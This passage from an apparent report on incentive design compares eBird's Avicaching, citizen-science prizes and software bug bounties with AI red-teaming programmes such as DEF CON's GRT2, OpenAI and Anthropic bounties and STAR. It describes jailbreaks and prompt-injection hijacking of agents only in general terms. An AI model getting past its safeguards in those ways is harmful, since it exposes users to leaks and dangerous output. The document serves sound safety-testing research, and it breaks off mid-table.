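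Starting from habits made sense because eBird had years of records without points and only a few weeks of records with them. Someone may prefer a particular marsh for reasons that no list of features would include, but her past visits still reflect that preference. The model only has to learn how people's choices change when points are offered.

The learning step looks for the feature weights that bring the predicted shares closest to the actual ones. It minimises the squared errors, counting active birdwatchers more heavily, and penalises large weights so that, with little evidence, the model predicts that people will do what they did before. Everyone gets the same weights because there were too few data to fit them separately. This means the model can't distinguish a birdwatcher who badly wants the prize from one who ignores it, unless their old habits differ.

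On data held back from training, the model's error was 0.26, where 0 is a perfect prediction. Assuming that nobody changed their habits gave an error of 0.36. A random forest, a machine-learning method that here predicted each place separately, did about as badly, at 0.37. An earlier model, in which each birdwatcher chooses the best set of places she can reach within a fixed travel budget, had an error of 0.93. But the researchers chose the held-back data at random instead of using the latest weeks. The test therefore shows that the model can fill gaps in the record. It doesn't show whether the model can forecast, which is necessary for setting next week's points.

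### Choosing all the rewards at once

Once the model's weights are set, the pricing step is a search for the rewards that make coverage most even. With three failure types and three possible bonuses, a computer can try all 27 combinations. The number of combinations grows quickly, reaching about 34 billion for 35 places with two possible rewards each.

Leader-follower problems are usually hard because each change in the rewards requires working out the followers' best response again. Xue and colleagues avoid this by combining the leader's and followers' problems into a single mixed integer program, in which all the relationships are linear and some unknowns must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve such programs.

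The trick depends on allowing only a few reward levels. The exponentials in the model aren't linear, but a computer can calculate them in advance for every level. In the three-type example, the number for scams is 20, 54 or 148 for a bonus of $0, $1 or $2. The program then selects one of these numbers using a yes-or-no variable for each level. The rescaling is the other obstacle, because the total depends on all the bonuses. The program treats the scaling factor as another unknown, and the requirement that the shares add up to 100% determines its value. The response model thus becomes a set of linear conditions on the organiser's choice.

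Medium-sized rewards are the hardest to optimise. People barely react to tiny rewards, so nearly every plan gives the same result. If rewards are huge, people go wherever they are offered, and the outcome is easy to predict. With medium-sized rewards, habit and distance also affect where people go, and changing the reward in one place by a single point can change the best reward to set elsewhere.

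Xue and colleagues confirmed this pattern on invented problems with up to 35 places, but only after modifying the software. It was at first slowest with small rewards, because it kept comparing useless alternatives even though such rewards hardly mattered. They then added upper and lower limits on how much each reward could change effort, which let the software discard most of those alternatives early. The slowness was purely computational and doesn't indicate which rewards are hardest to get people to accept.

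### Results in New York

The game had 50 reward sites, mainly in farmland and forest that birdwatchers had neglected. Every point improved a player's chances in a lottery for a pair of Zeiss binoculars, and eBird changed the points each week. Ian Davies of the Cornell Lab also appealed to local birdwatchers' wish to improve the data when he invited them to play. By the beginning of May, sites were worth between 2 and 10 points, and players could earn points at the same site repeatedly if their checklists were more than an hour apart. Davies reported 26 participants and more than 275 checklists by then, and said over 40 people had joined by July.

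Between 15 June and 15 September 2015, 482 of the 2,522 observations (19.1%) in the two counties came from reward sites. Cortland, the more neglected county, received 202 observations, compared with 87 in the same months of 2013 and 2014 combined. Unevenness, measured with squared gaps, fell from 0.017 in both 2013 and 2014 to 0.013 in 2015.

The new data also improved predictions. Xue and colleagues trained models to predict where four bird species occur in Cortland, with and without the observations from reward sites. They scored the models by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes and is lower for better predictions. With the extra observations, the loss fell from 0.44 to 0.30 for the ovenbird and from 0.51 to 0.38 for the wood thrush, both forest birds. It fell from 0.48 to 0.41 for the white-throated sparrow but only from 0.47 to 0.46 for the house finch, which often lives near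 buildings. Some of the gain might have come from having more checklists, regardless of where they were collected. But the pattern across species is what one would expect if visits to neglected habitats mattered.

These are before-and-after comparisons without a control group. eBird chose the reward sites because they had no records, so their counts could only rise, and some would probably have had visitors in 2015 anyway. Xue and colleagues describe the 19.1% as effort moved from over-sampled places, but some of it may have come from extra trips. Still, unevenness was the same in both earlier years and then fell by about a quarter, so the game probably caused much of the change.

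It is less clear whether setting points by predicting people's responses contributed anything. The players also got a map of neglected sites, regular messages and a ranking, and no comparison group received points set by a simpler method. By autumn 2016, eBird was using a rough rule that gave more points for places with fewer past checklists. That round had a different purpose, to measure how roads affect which birds people record, so the change doesn't mean the optimisation had failed. But a rule like this might have achieved most of the 2015 results without a response model.

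The players were also volunteers from the Cornell Lab's home area, and Tompkins, the other county in the game, is the best covered in eBird. Such volunteers may respond strongly to points because they already care about the project. A crowdworker who needs the money may respond much more strongly to cash and not at all to points.

The lottery makes the results harder to apply to cash bonuses. With a fixed prize, the organiser knows the total cost in advance, but each point loses value as other people earn more points. If the number of points in the draw doubles, each point's chance of winning halves. Predictions learned from 26 players in spring might therefore be wrong for 40 in summer. A $2 cash bonus keeps its value, but the total cost depends on how people respond. Avicaching's reward-setting step had no budget limit, and an organiser paying cash would have to add one.

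*GPU-accelerated Principal-Agent Game for Scalable Citizen Science* (Kabra, Xue and Gomes, 2019) replaced the older methods with neural networks, which captured birdwatchers' behaviour better and ran much faster on graphics processors. These improvements make the method practical for larger problems, but they don't show whether optimised rewards work better than a simple rule in the field.

### Other incentives for volunteers

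Rewards that don't target gaps can increase the number of records while making them less varied. *Explicit incentives increase citizen science recordings* (Diekert, Munzinger and colleagues, 2023) studied a prize draw on the German nature site naturgucker.de in the winter of 2020–21. Every sighting counted as a ticket in the draw, and the prizes included binoculars worth about €1,800. The study compared the site with iNaturalist, a platform with no draw, to allow for weather and season.

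The draw added 1.28 records per day around each weather station, an increase of about 15%, at a cost of roughly 39 cents per extra record. (A separate analysis of naturgucker.de alone gave 10%.) Only the most active tenth of contributors responded, and the number of species recorded fell relative to iNaturalist. Records of species other than the most common birds also rose, and possible duplicates were too few to explain the increase. The draw did narrow one gap, the usual shortage of records on working days.

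The comparison assumes that the two platforms would have followed the same trend without the draw. Their difference was steady in the weeks before it, which supports this assumption. The researchers also repeated the analysis 1,000 times with randomly assigned draw dates, and only five of these runs gave a larger estimated effect than the real date.

A randomised trial in Japan gives stronger evidence. Sasaki, Kubo and Kitano (2025), in *Prosocial and financial incentives for biodiversity conservation*, divided 830 users of a wildlife photo app into three groups for two working weeks. One group earned 25 yen, about 18 US cents, for each different species they posted, up to ten a week. For the second group, the same amount went to protecting endangered species. The third group had no such incentive.

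Cash raised the number of different species per person by 57% in the first week and 52% in the second. In the first week, the extra posts were mainly of common and invasive species. One would expect this from a flat rate, because participants were paid as much for a sparrow as for an endangered beetle, and the sparrow took less time to find. In a follow-up survey that only about half of the participants answered, people in the cash group reported walking no further than those without an incentive, so they may have looked harder in familiar places instead of exploring new ones.

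Donations didn't clearly increase the total but seemed to attract people to rare species. In the second week, posts of rare species rose from about 0.5 to 1.3 per person. This would help organisers if it held up, but the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance, and the gap between donations and cash is small enough to be chance. A single enthusiast can also distort an average, and one person in the donation group posted 375 species in a week.

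Neither incentive had a lasting effect once it ended. In a 2024 preprint of the study, Sasaki and colleagues noted that they couldn't tell how much the incentives reduced bias in the records or how people would respond to repeated use of the same incentive.

#### Maps without money

People may not need payment if they know where the gaps are and care about filling them. FrogID, an Australian Museum project, asks volunteers to record frog calls on their phones. In a 2020–2021 experiment, volunteers in four local government areas saw maps that rated each place from 1 to 5 points by how badly the project needed records there. The museum updated the maps every two weeks, and two of the areas also had a leaderboard.

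The Australian Museum's *Choose your own adventure with FrogID* reports that people made significantly more recordings in high-priority places and fewer in low-priority ones, and that the shift was larger where there was a leaderboard. Each condition had only two areas, so the larger shift could easily be due to local differences. In *Experimental evidence that behavioral nudges in citizen science projects can improve biodiversity*, Callaghan, Thompson and colleagues (2023) conclude more cautiously that volunteers are willing to follow priorities that change as data come in.

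These results support Walter's suggestion of showing red-teamers a map of earlier findings. But volunteers had told the museum that they took part mainly to help science and conservation, and people who test chatbots for a living may have other motives.

#### When incentives don't work

Incentives did not reliably increase participation in two trials of a phone app that records mosquitoes. *What incentives encourage local communities to collect and upload mosquito sound data* (2023) reports that people in Tanzania who received money, text-message reminders or both uploaded less than people who received neither. Money alone helped only in the last two weeks. *Do monetary incentives encourage local communities to collect and upload mosquito sound* (2025) reports that incentives had no significant effect on activity over the whole trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and that differences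 between communities mattered more, though incentives improved effort for part of the time at one of the sites.

An organiser shouldn't assume that *w* is positive, let alone reuse its value from another project. But these trials measured whether people collected more data, and an incentive that doesn't increase total effort could still change where people direct it.

### Requirements for AI testing

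None of the AI testing programmes described so far set bonuses using a learned model of which cases testers choose. The 2025 experiments on novelty pay used a fixed formula. Yin and Chen's system did learn from workers' responses, but it only decided when to offer a bonus on word puzzles. Whether setting bonuses from a model of testers' choices would work depends on several conditions that Avicaching met but red-teaming often doesn't.

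The organiser needs a list of categories and a reliable way to assign each test to one. Birdwatching sites have coordinates, but an attack that uses malicious code to run a scam could be classed as either malicious code or a scam, and the tester will choose whichever pays more. Bonuses for listed types also draw people away from unlisted ones. If 5% of tests explored unlisted failures before the bonuses were introduced, the bonuses of $0, $1 and $2 in the example would cut that share to 2.6% when *w* is 1. An organiser can protect work on unlisted failures by paying for it separately.

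An organiser also needs repeated rounds to learn how people respond to bonuses. Avicaching ran weekly rounds for months and had years of earlier records. Red-teamers often work just before a release, and a newly recruited group has no record of what it does without bonuses. The organiser would have to start with a round at flat pay, which is realistic for continuous testing but not for a one-week exercise.

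With enough rounds, an organiser can manage without a good estimate of *w*. Suppose it assumes that *w* is 1 when the true value is 0.3. After each round, it adds to the bonuses the amount that would make the shares equal if *w* were 1. After five adjustments, the shares of insults, scams and malicious code are about 40%, 32% and 28%. But if it assumes 0.3 and the true value is 1, each adjustment overshoots by more than the last, and testers swing from one area to another. Starting with small bonuses and raising them gradually is therefore safer.

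People's responses also have to stay reasonably stable. The birds in a forest change little from one week to the next, but a developer may fix a failure as soon as somebody reports it. If malicious code then takes three times as long to elicit, the old bonus will attract fewer testers even though their preferences haven't changed. The Avicaching model included the number of species a visitor could expect to see, and a version for red-teaming could include the recent success rate. It would also need to replace distance with a measure of how hard it is to switch tasks. A tester who writes insults can probably switch to scams quickly, but she may need months of training to judge malicious code.

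The organiser must also be able to check the work it rewards. *Improving big citizen science data* (2019) argues that projects should reward people for looking in particular places at particular times rather than for finding particular species, because this leaves less room for gaming. Avicaching did this, giving players points even if they saw nothing unusual. Paying red-teamers for serious but unsuccessful attempts follows the same principle but is harder to check, because a transcript of failed attacks, unlike a list of common birds, is useful only if the tester tried properly.

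Finally, red-teamers who return can try to influence later rewards, as they can with exploration bonuses. About 40 birdwatchers competing for one pair of binoculars probably had little reason to try this, but a small professional team might hold back to push a bonus up. In the example, bonuses of $1.25 on scams and $1.95 on malicious code would produce an even split if testers had a *w* of 1. If those testers behaved as though their *w* were 0.3, the organiser would offer $4.18 and $6.49 to get the same split.

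## Bounties for chosen kinds of failure

An organiser has to know who its testers are and what they usually test to predict how they will respond to a bonus. But a bounty is open to strangers, who choose their own hours and get in touch only when they have something to report. The organiser can influence them only through the rules it publishes.

The scope lists the failures that can earn money, and people working for money have little reason to look for anything else. The price table sets the reward for each kind of failure. The duplicate rule determines who gets paid when several people report the same failure. Usually only the first valid report earns money, which, as with the ten testers, draws too many people to promising areas. Slow repairs waste more effort, because others can keep finding and reporting a known failure without being paid.

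Almost all the evidence on bounties comes from software security, where an engineer can usually reproduce a bug and see what access it gives. That evidence applies best to AI failures a reviewer can check the same way, such as an attack that makes an AI agent leak a user's emails, and less well to bad advice.

### Google's price increase

In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bug bounty from $31,337 to $101,010 for "Tier 0" bugs, which affect systems of global importance. Rewards for Tier 3, the lowest tier, stayed the same. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), Wang, Banchio and colleagues, all of whom worked at Google, studied the effect on 957 distinct, confirmed bugs that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024. They ended the study in December 2024 because other companies raised their rewards in 2025 and AI tools for finding bugs became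 popular.

The comparison group was two Google programmes whose posted rewards had not changed, one for abuse of Google's products and one for its open-source software. In total, 199 people reported 367 bugs to these two programmes. Very few people moved between the programmes, so the reward increase probably didn't draw many people away from the comparison group.

| Bugs in the programme with higher rewards | Per month before | Per month after | Supply elasticity (95% interval) |
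|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit (exceptionally good reports) | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

Supply elasticity is the percentage change in findings for a 1% change in reward. Average payments rose by 177% and the number of bugs by 37%, so the overall elasticity is 37/177, or about 0.21.

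The total rose by about 13 bugs a month, but the higher rewards may not have caused this. Wang and colleagues fitted separate trends to the months before and after July 2024 and estimated a jump of about 10 bugs a month between them, with a 95% interval from −8 to 28. In October, Google also started a separate bounty for its cloud products with similar rewards, and the publicity may have attracted reports. Without the cloud bugs, the total didn't rise, although a large grant that occupied some of the best researchers in December may have reduced it.

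The evidence for Tier 0 is better. The estimated increase was 2.3 bugs a month (*p* = 0.028), and it remained when the researchers removed the cloud bugs. The comparison programmes showed no significant change in any type of bug. Still, people had been finding only about one Tier 0 bug every three months, so the elasticity of 7.24 is very imprecise. The result also depends on the measure used, since bugs that Google's reviewers rated as severe responded hardly more than bugs in general.

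The elasticities also depend on the average payment per bug, which is a poor measure of posted rewards. This average rose by 76% in the comparison programmes, where posted rewards were unchanged. In the main programme, it rose partly because people found more of the high-reward bugs, so the overall elasticity understates the response to posted rewards.

#### The middle of the price table

The share of Tier 2 bugs fell from about 29% to 14%, which, given the totals, means a drop from roughly ten a month to seven. Wang and colleagues suggest that people moved their effort to more valuable bugs, and that this may be an improvement because medium-value bugs also take time to review. But if Tier 2 had contained a neglected type of failure, the higher rewards elsewhere would have made the neglect worse, as in the earlier example, where a bonus for malicious code alone drew testers away from scams.

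Google's average monthly payments also rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, an increase of roughly $11,500 for each additional bug. Most of the extra money went to higher rewards for bugs that people might have reported anyway. The extra spending could still be worthwhile if the additional bugs were serious enough.

#### Veterans and newcomers

After July 2024, people who had taken part before then found a larger share of the Tier 0 and high-merit bugs than veterans had in earlier periods. The higher rewards therefore seem to have redirected people who already knew Google's systems. The number of newcomers didn't rise noticeably, but a small group of them were much more productive than earlier newcomers, and most of that group had not come from other Google programmes.

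Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing professionals, who earn much of their income from bounties, from users who come across a bug while using a product. The reward has to be large enough for these users to write a report, but raising it further won't make them come across more bugs. Professionals can decide to spend three months on a difficult system if the reward is large enough. This explanation is plausible, although the data contain nothing about people's jobs or their work for other companies.

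### The low elasticity on HackerOne

Earlier evidence suggested that bounty hunters hardly respond to money. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, analysed more than 3,800 monthly observations of programmes on HackerOne, which runs bounties for many companies, from August 2014 to January 2020. They tried to separate the effect of a bounty from other influences on the number of reports. At the median, the elasticity was between 0.1 and 0.2, so a 10% higher bounty brought only 1% to 2% more valid reports. They concluded that bounty hunters are largely motivated by things other than money, such as reputation and the chance of a job.

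This agrees with Google's overall figure of 0.21. The large responses at Google appear only among particular kinds of bug, and Sridhar and Ng could not have detected such a difference because they had no measure of severity. Bounties can therefore have a strong effect on what people look for even when the overall elasticity is low. An organiser that wants to fill gaps should care more about that effect, because it needs people to look elsewhere and may not need more reports in total.

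Programmes on HackerOne also received fewer valid reports as they aged, presumably because people had already found the easy bugs. Sridhar and Ng suggest that widening a programme's scope may offset this decline. That sounds right, but they had no measure of scope either, and their model explained only 40% of the variation in reports.

### Repricing an AI bounty halfway through

The second Generative Red Team event, at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, is a rare case of an AI bounty whose organisers changed the payouts while participants were working. Over two days, 495 people tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a model meant to block harmful requests and replies. The organisers paid for evidence that OLMo's model card, the document describing its intended uses and limits, was wrong or incomplete. They had deliberately filled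 the card with claims the model couldn't meet.

Many participants instead submitted a single prompt that had produced harmful output. These were often jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards by disguising what the user wants. The organisers didn't consider this enough. As AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* points out, if a model behaves properly 99% of the time, finding a failure takes only about 100 attempts on average. One failure doesn't show whether the model has a systematic weakness.

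After half a day of judging, the organisers raised the reward for a systematic flaw tenfold, to $500. They also added a $50 reward for a single valid prompt, to give beginners something to aim for. They rejudged all existing reports under the new rules and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. They then barred jailbreaks from the $50 tier. A jailbreak could still earn $500, but only as part of the evidence for a general flaw.

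#### The outcome

McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is AI*, report that participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. One security engineer started by submitting single jailbreaks. He was frustrated when the judges rejected them, and again when they barred jailbreaks from the lower tier. After several talks with the judges, he gathered evidence of systematic failures and won two $500 bounties, plus $1,000 for the best body of work. His total was $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid out.

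McGregor and colleagues believe that the participant would not have persisted without the early $50 payments and would not have changed his approach without the stricter rule. They still recommend paying something for single examples, but with limits, because people could mass-produce jailbreaks at $50 each. His case supports this, but he also received a lot of personal advice, and with only one person it is impossible to separate the effect of the advice from that of the payments.

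The new prices rewarded better evidence but apparently did little to widen the range of subjects. Most reports over the whole event were about getting past the safeguards, as one would expect from hackers. WildGuard's settings were also more permissive than the organisers had intended, which made jailbreaks easier.

A participant with a background in policy research and testing neural networks found a different kind of problem. The model card implied that OLMo was suitable for all common uses, so he asked it for legal advice, and it readily gave some that was wrong or invented. He needed no trick to find this, and the danger was real, because lawyers had already filed court papers citing cases that other chatbots had made up. The organisers changed the model card to rule out legal advice. The $500 bounty was the same for everyone, but it took someone with different interests to test legal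 advice.

### A race between researchers and criminals

In the earlier models of testers, no one finds a failure until someone is paid to look for it, but in software security criminals are also searching. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models this as a leader-follower game. A software company first sets its release date and its bounties for severe and minor bugs. Honest experts and criminals then decide how hard to search for severe bugs, and only the first to find one benefits. Less skilled honest researchers search only for minor bugs.

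If the experts concentrate on severe bugs, the company's best bounty for one is

*p* = ½[*L* + (*c*ₑ/*c*ₐ)*W* − *R*] − ½(*n* + *m*)(*n* + *m* − 1)*c*ₑ / (*mK*)

Here *L* is the company's loss if a criminal finds the bug first, *W* is the criminal's expected gain, and *R* is the value of the recognition an honest expert gets. There are *n* experts with search cost *c*ₑ and *m* criminals with search cost *c*ₐ, and *K* is the probability that a severe bug remains at release. The bounty should rise with the company's loss and the criminal's gain, and fall by 50 cents for each extra dollar's worth of recognition, because recognition partly replaces cash.

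Suppose a breach would cost the company $100,000 and earn a criminal $50,000, and recognition is worth $20,000. There are five experts and ten criminals, *K* is 0.5, and both search costs are 2 (with money in thousands). The first part of the formula is $65,000 and the second is $42,000, so the best bounty is $23,000. This bounty raises the chance that an expert wins the race from 21% to 31% and lowers the company's expected cost, including the bounty, from about $39,300 to $38,200.

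In the model, a bounty programme always increases profit if the best bounty is positive and both sides have some chance of winning. But in this example, the formula gives no bounty when a breach costs the company less than $54,000. Since only the company's own losses count, a failure that cost it $50,000 and its users $1 million would earn no bounty. Gal-Or and colleagues say they set out to explain what companies will do, not to recommend what would be best for society.

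Many failures of AI systems, such as a chatbot's bad legal advice, don't attract criminals, so the model's rule for minor bugs fits them better. That rule sets the bounty at half the expected cost of leaving the bug for users to find. If users have a 40% chance of finding a failure and that would cost the company $5,000, the bounty is $1,000.

### Floods of AI-written reports

Gal-Or and colleagues discuss the cost of reading reports but leave it out of their formula. That cost has become a serious problem since 2025 because AI tools can write a convincing bug report in seconds, whether or not the bug exists. If a report costs 10 cents to produce and one in 1,000 wins $500, each report sent at random earns an average of 50 cents. At $20 a review, the organiser would spend $20,000 to find one bug worth $500.

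The free software project curl, which makes a program for transferring data between computers, ended its bug bounty in January 2026. ITPro's *Google pauses open source bug bounty scheme over AI slop submissions* (2026) reports that curl had received seven AI-generated submissions within sixteen hours. According to curl's notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, bounties gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems. The project still accepts unpaid reports.

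On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme until at least early 2027. It said that automated reports were increasing and that the vast majority were invalid. The programme was one of the two comparison programmes in the study of Google's price increase, so the quieter conditions of 2024 no longer hold. Intel has also suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* reports that experts suspect AI-written reports were the reason, but Intel has not confirmed this.

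AI tools also find real bugs, often the same ones. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that from January it would publish serious bugs 30 days, instead of 90, after reporting them to the software's maintainers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) explains that Anthropic increasingly sees different models rediscover the same bug. Bounty programs therefore have more duplicate reports to read. Each person is also less likely to be the first to report an obvious bug, which might push skilled people towards less obvious ones.

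#### Rules against spam

Bounty platforms have responded by making reports harder to submit. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists many of the new rules. GitHub requires a working demonstration of each bug. Immunefi limits new members to one report a day until one of their reports earns money. On Cantina, people pay a deposit with each report and lose it if the report is spam. The Node.js project blocks newcomers with no track record.

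A deposit could work well against random reports. If each report costs 10 cents and earns 50 cents on average, losing a $1 deposit on nearly every one turns the profit into a loss. However, honest researchers also pay the costs of these rules, which criminals avoid because they never use the platforms.

Oyama and colleagues extend the model of Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang to weigh the two effects. They add a cost of taking part, *f*, for every honest expert. Experts join until the next one would expect to earn no more than *f*, so stricter rules reduce their number. Oyama and colleagues also add a cost, *β*, to the company for each unit of the experts' combined search effort, because more searching produces more reports to read.

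In the main example, stricter rules raise *f* from 0.1285 to 0.1750, and the number of experts falls from about 26 to 9. The company has less to read and pays fewer bounties, but criminals win more races. Costs are in the model's own units.

| Cost of reading reports (*β*) | Company's total cost before the stricter rules | Company's total cost after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
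| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

The company breaks even at a *β* of about 0.211. Below that, the rules cost it more in breaches than they save in reading and bounties. Oyama and colleagues found a threshold in all 14 sets of numbers they tried, though in five of them it appeared only because the stricter rules drove out every expert. The threshold rises with the damage a breach would do, so strict rules are most likely to hurt the companies that a breach would damage most.

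A platform might not notice the harm, because the success rate per person improves even though fewer bugs are found in total. With fewer rivals, each remaining expert wins 2.3% of races instead of 1.7%.

#### How far to trust the threshold

The result holds for a company that leaves its bounty unchanged when the platform tightens its rules. In the main example, a company that keeps adjusting its bounty never gains from stricter rules, because it could get the same reduction in reports by paying less. The model also assumes that honest researchers and criminals look for the same bugs. Some evidence suggests they often don't, in which case losing researchers would do less damage.

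More seriously, the model contains no worthless reports. Every report comes from an expert's real search, so the rules can save the company money only by driving away people who would have found something. The whole purpose of the rules was to remove spam, and the model omits this benefit. It therefore shows how strict rules can do harm, but a particular company can't use it to determine whether its own rules are too strict. The value of 0.211 can't be read as a dollar amount.

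A filter that rejected only worthless reports would be better than any general barrier, but it is hard to build. For example, the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys and got nothing, because reviewers wanted proof that the keys worked, and getting that proof would have meant breaking into a system.

Rules based on a person's record are probably the most harmful to the search for neglected cases. McGregor and colleagues recommend a reputation system after reviewing many weak reports at DEF CON, and it would certainly have saved them time. But the participant who found the legal-advice problem came from policy research, and someone with that background may have no record on a bug bounty platform. Letting newcomers submit one report at a time seems a better compromise than shutting them out.

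### What the leading AI developers pay for

OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks in which text from an outsider, such as an instruction hidden on a web page, takes over a user's AI agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. It also covers harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, leaks of the company's confidential information and ways to get around account bans. SecurityWeek reports a maximum reward of $7,500 for serious, consistently reproducible problems submitted with suggested fixes.

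Jailbreaks are out of scope, as are breaches of OpenAI's content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety, such as getting the model to use rude language or give information that anyone could find with a search engine. These limits exclude the easy findings that overwhelmed the judges at DEF CON.

A hijacking attack must also work at least half the time, which makes it easy to verify. But an attack that works 10% of the time could still hijack 100 agents if a criminal tried it on 1,000 people, and the rule gives researchers no reason to report it unless they can make it more reliable. OpenAI judges failures outside the listed categories case by case, looking for a direct path to user harm and specific steps to fix the problem.

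OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks through private programmes. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology, meaning a method that defeats the model's safeguards across a fixed set of biosafety questions, from $25,000 to $50,000. People must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. The new reward is nearly seven times the top public one, so researchers can easily see what OpenAI most wants them to find. But it gives them little reason to look for dangerous biology questions outside the set, although the company may give smaller awards for partial success.

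Anthropic pays people through HackerOne for jailbreaks that unlock a model's hacking abilities. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) describes how the company grades them. The criteria include how well known the method is, how easily someone could turn it into a tool, and whether it works for one prompt, one type of prompt or everything the user asks afterwards. Grading by breadth rewards the systematic evidence that the DEF CON organisers wanted. Grading by how well known a method is resembles a novelty score, except that people judge the novelty.

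*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI failures. It reports that Google's AI bounty accepts three of the four categories of prompt attack that the company defines. Google sends reports about the content of a model's answers to other channels.

These bounties give outsiders the clearest incentives to look for hijacked agents, leaks, and jailbreaks in biology and hacking. They offer little or nothing for biased or invented answers, bad medical or legal advice, or replies that encourage a distressed user's delusions. Failures that appear only occasionally, or only over weeks of conversation, are also a poor fit for the rules. Developers may test for all of these in other ways, but outsiders who find them usually have to report them for free.

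### Whether to widen the scope

The obvious remedy is to pay for reports of more kinds of failure. Longpre and colleagues built a reporting form that accepts any flaw in any AI system, including one that hasn't yet harmed anyone, and can send a single report to several developers at once. This helps because many researchers they spoke to didn't know where to report a flaw or whether it was in scope. But the form doesn't pay anyone to search for flaws.

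Before a bounty can be paid, someone must decide whether the report qualifies. At DEF CON, McGregor and colleagues found that whether an answer was harmful could depend on why the user had asked, and that some material is illegal in one country and celebrated in another. They compare judging each report to a small peer review that sometimes involves a lawyer or another specialist. If an expert had spent two hours on each of the 200 reports at $100 an hour, judging would have cost $40,000, more than five times what the participants earned.

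They suggest that a developer who can't judge reports about some use of its model should consider prohibiting that use. This is honest, but it could also become an easy way to narrow the bounty's scope. People can still ask a model for legal advice, for example, even if its model card prohibits that use.

#### Making vague harms measurable

Some vague harms become much easier to judge when the organiser asks for a comparison. In 2021, Twitter held a small bias bounty for its photo-cropping algorithm. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered artificial portraits and showed that the algorithm tended to favour faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. The judges could see how the algorithm's scores changed with the face, so they didn't have to decide whether a single crop was offensive. Kulynych won $3,500, which is little for work of this kind.

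Researchers can run similar tests on chatbots. A researcher could send the same question about a job application under different names and measure whether the advice changes. To measure how often a chatbot invents legal cases, she could ask it 40 varied questions and count the answers that cite a case that doesn't exist. If 12 do, the failure rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 45%. The organiser can then check the claim with fresh questions of the same kind, but also needs a record of every attempt, so that nobody can run 400 questions and submit the worst 40. The DEF CON event recorded every prompt and reply for this reason.

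Prices for such findings are harder to set. The formula for severe bugs depends on the cost of a breach and a criminal's gain, but nobody can convincingly estimate the cost of giving millions of people slightly worse career advice. Paying by the strength of the evidence, as at DEF CON, avoids guessing the damage in each case. An organiser could pay $50 for a plausible example, limit each person to a few of these, and pay $500 or more for a measured failure that it can reproduce. The higher payment should also vary, in a few broad bands, with how many users the failure could affect and how badly. Otherwise, people will measure whatever is easiest.

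Bounties wouldn't work for every neglected failure. Finding out whether a chatbot makes people lonelier over six months, for example, takes a proper study, which costs far more than any likely bounty and might find nothing. An organiser would do better to commission that study than to hope a stranger runs it for the chance of a prize. For failures that one person can demonstrate in a few days, the main obstacle is the cost of judging reports, and a developer could add these categories one at a time to see how many reports it can handle.

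## Assigning cases instead of pricing them

An organiser who already knows which cases lack tests can tell people what to test instead of adjusting rewards. In the earlier example of ten testers and two areas, the organiser had to more than double the neglected area's prize to move three testers there. If the testers earn an hourly wage, the organiser can assign three of them to that area. The organiser also doesn't need to predict how people will respond to rewards, which eBird had to do in Avicaching.

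Organisers can assign neglected cases only if they know what those cases are. Anthropic could have told some of its crowdworkers to ask for malicious code if anyone had noticed in time that nobody was asking for it. The organisers at DEF CON couldn't have assigned tests of OLMo's legal advice because they hadn't thought of them, but their bounty for any systematic flaw could still reward the participant who did. Assignment also ignores what testers know about themselves, so a chemist might spend the day testing for insults.

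Some exercises combine assigned cases with prizes. Feffer and colleagues describe a public competition, run with the UK's AI Security Institute, in which at least 1,000 people tried to make AI agents misbehave. The organisers named the categories of misbehaviour in the instructions, and prize money encouraged entrants to find their own ways of causing each one.

### STAR

STAR is the best documented use of assignment in AI red-teaming. In January 2024, Weidinger and colleagues had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. Before each conversation, software filled in a template with up to five parameters. The resulting instructions told the red-teamer which rule to make the chatbot break, how aggressively to try, and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information. The red-teamer chose the topic. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a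 group to target, defined by race, gender or both.

Participants earned at least the local living wage for their time, so they had no financial reason to rush. Red-teaming took 1,614 hours, or about 12 minutes a conversation, and judging the results took about the same amount of time.

Because the software combined parameters at random, the researchers could look for patterns across combinations. The chatbot was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Red-teamers who tested race and gender separately would have missed this, because the chatbot was not significantly more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about any single race or gender.

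Such detail soon becomes expensive. With four races and two genders, 100 conversations per combination means 800 in total. Adding five religions would raise that to 4,000.

#### Coverage compared with earlier exercises

Weidinger and colleagues mapped samples from STAR, the Anthropic exercise and a 2023 public event at DEF CON onto the 20 clusters described earlier. The figures below come from the cluster counts.

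| | Anthropic | DEF CON 2023 | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
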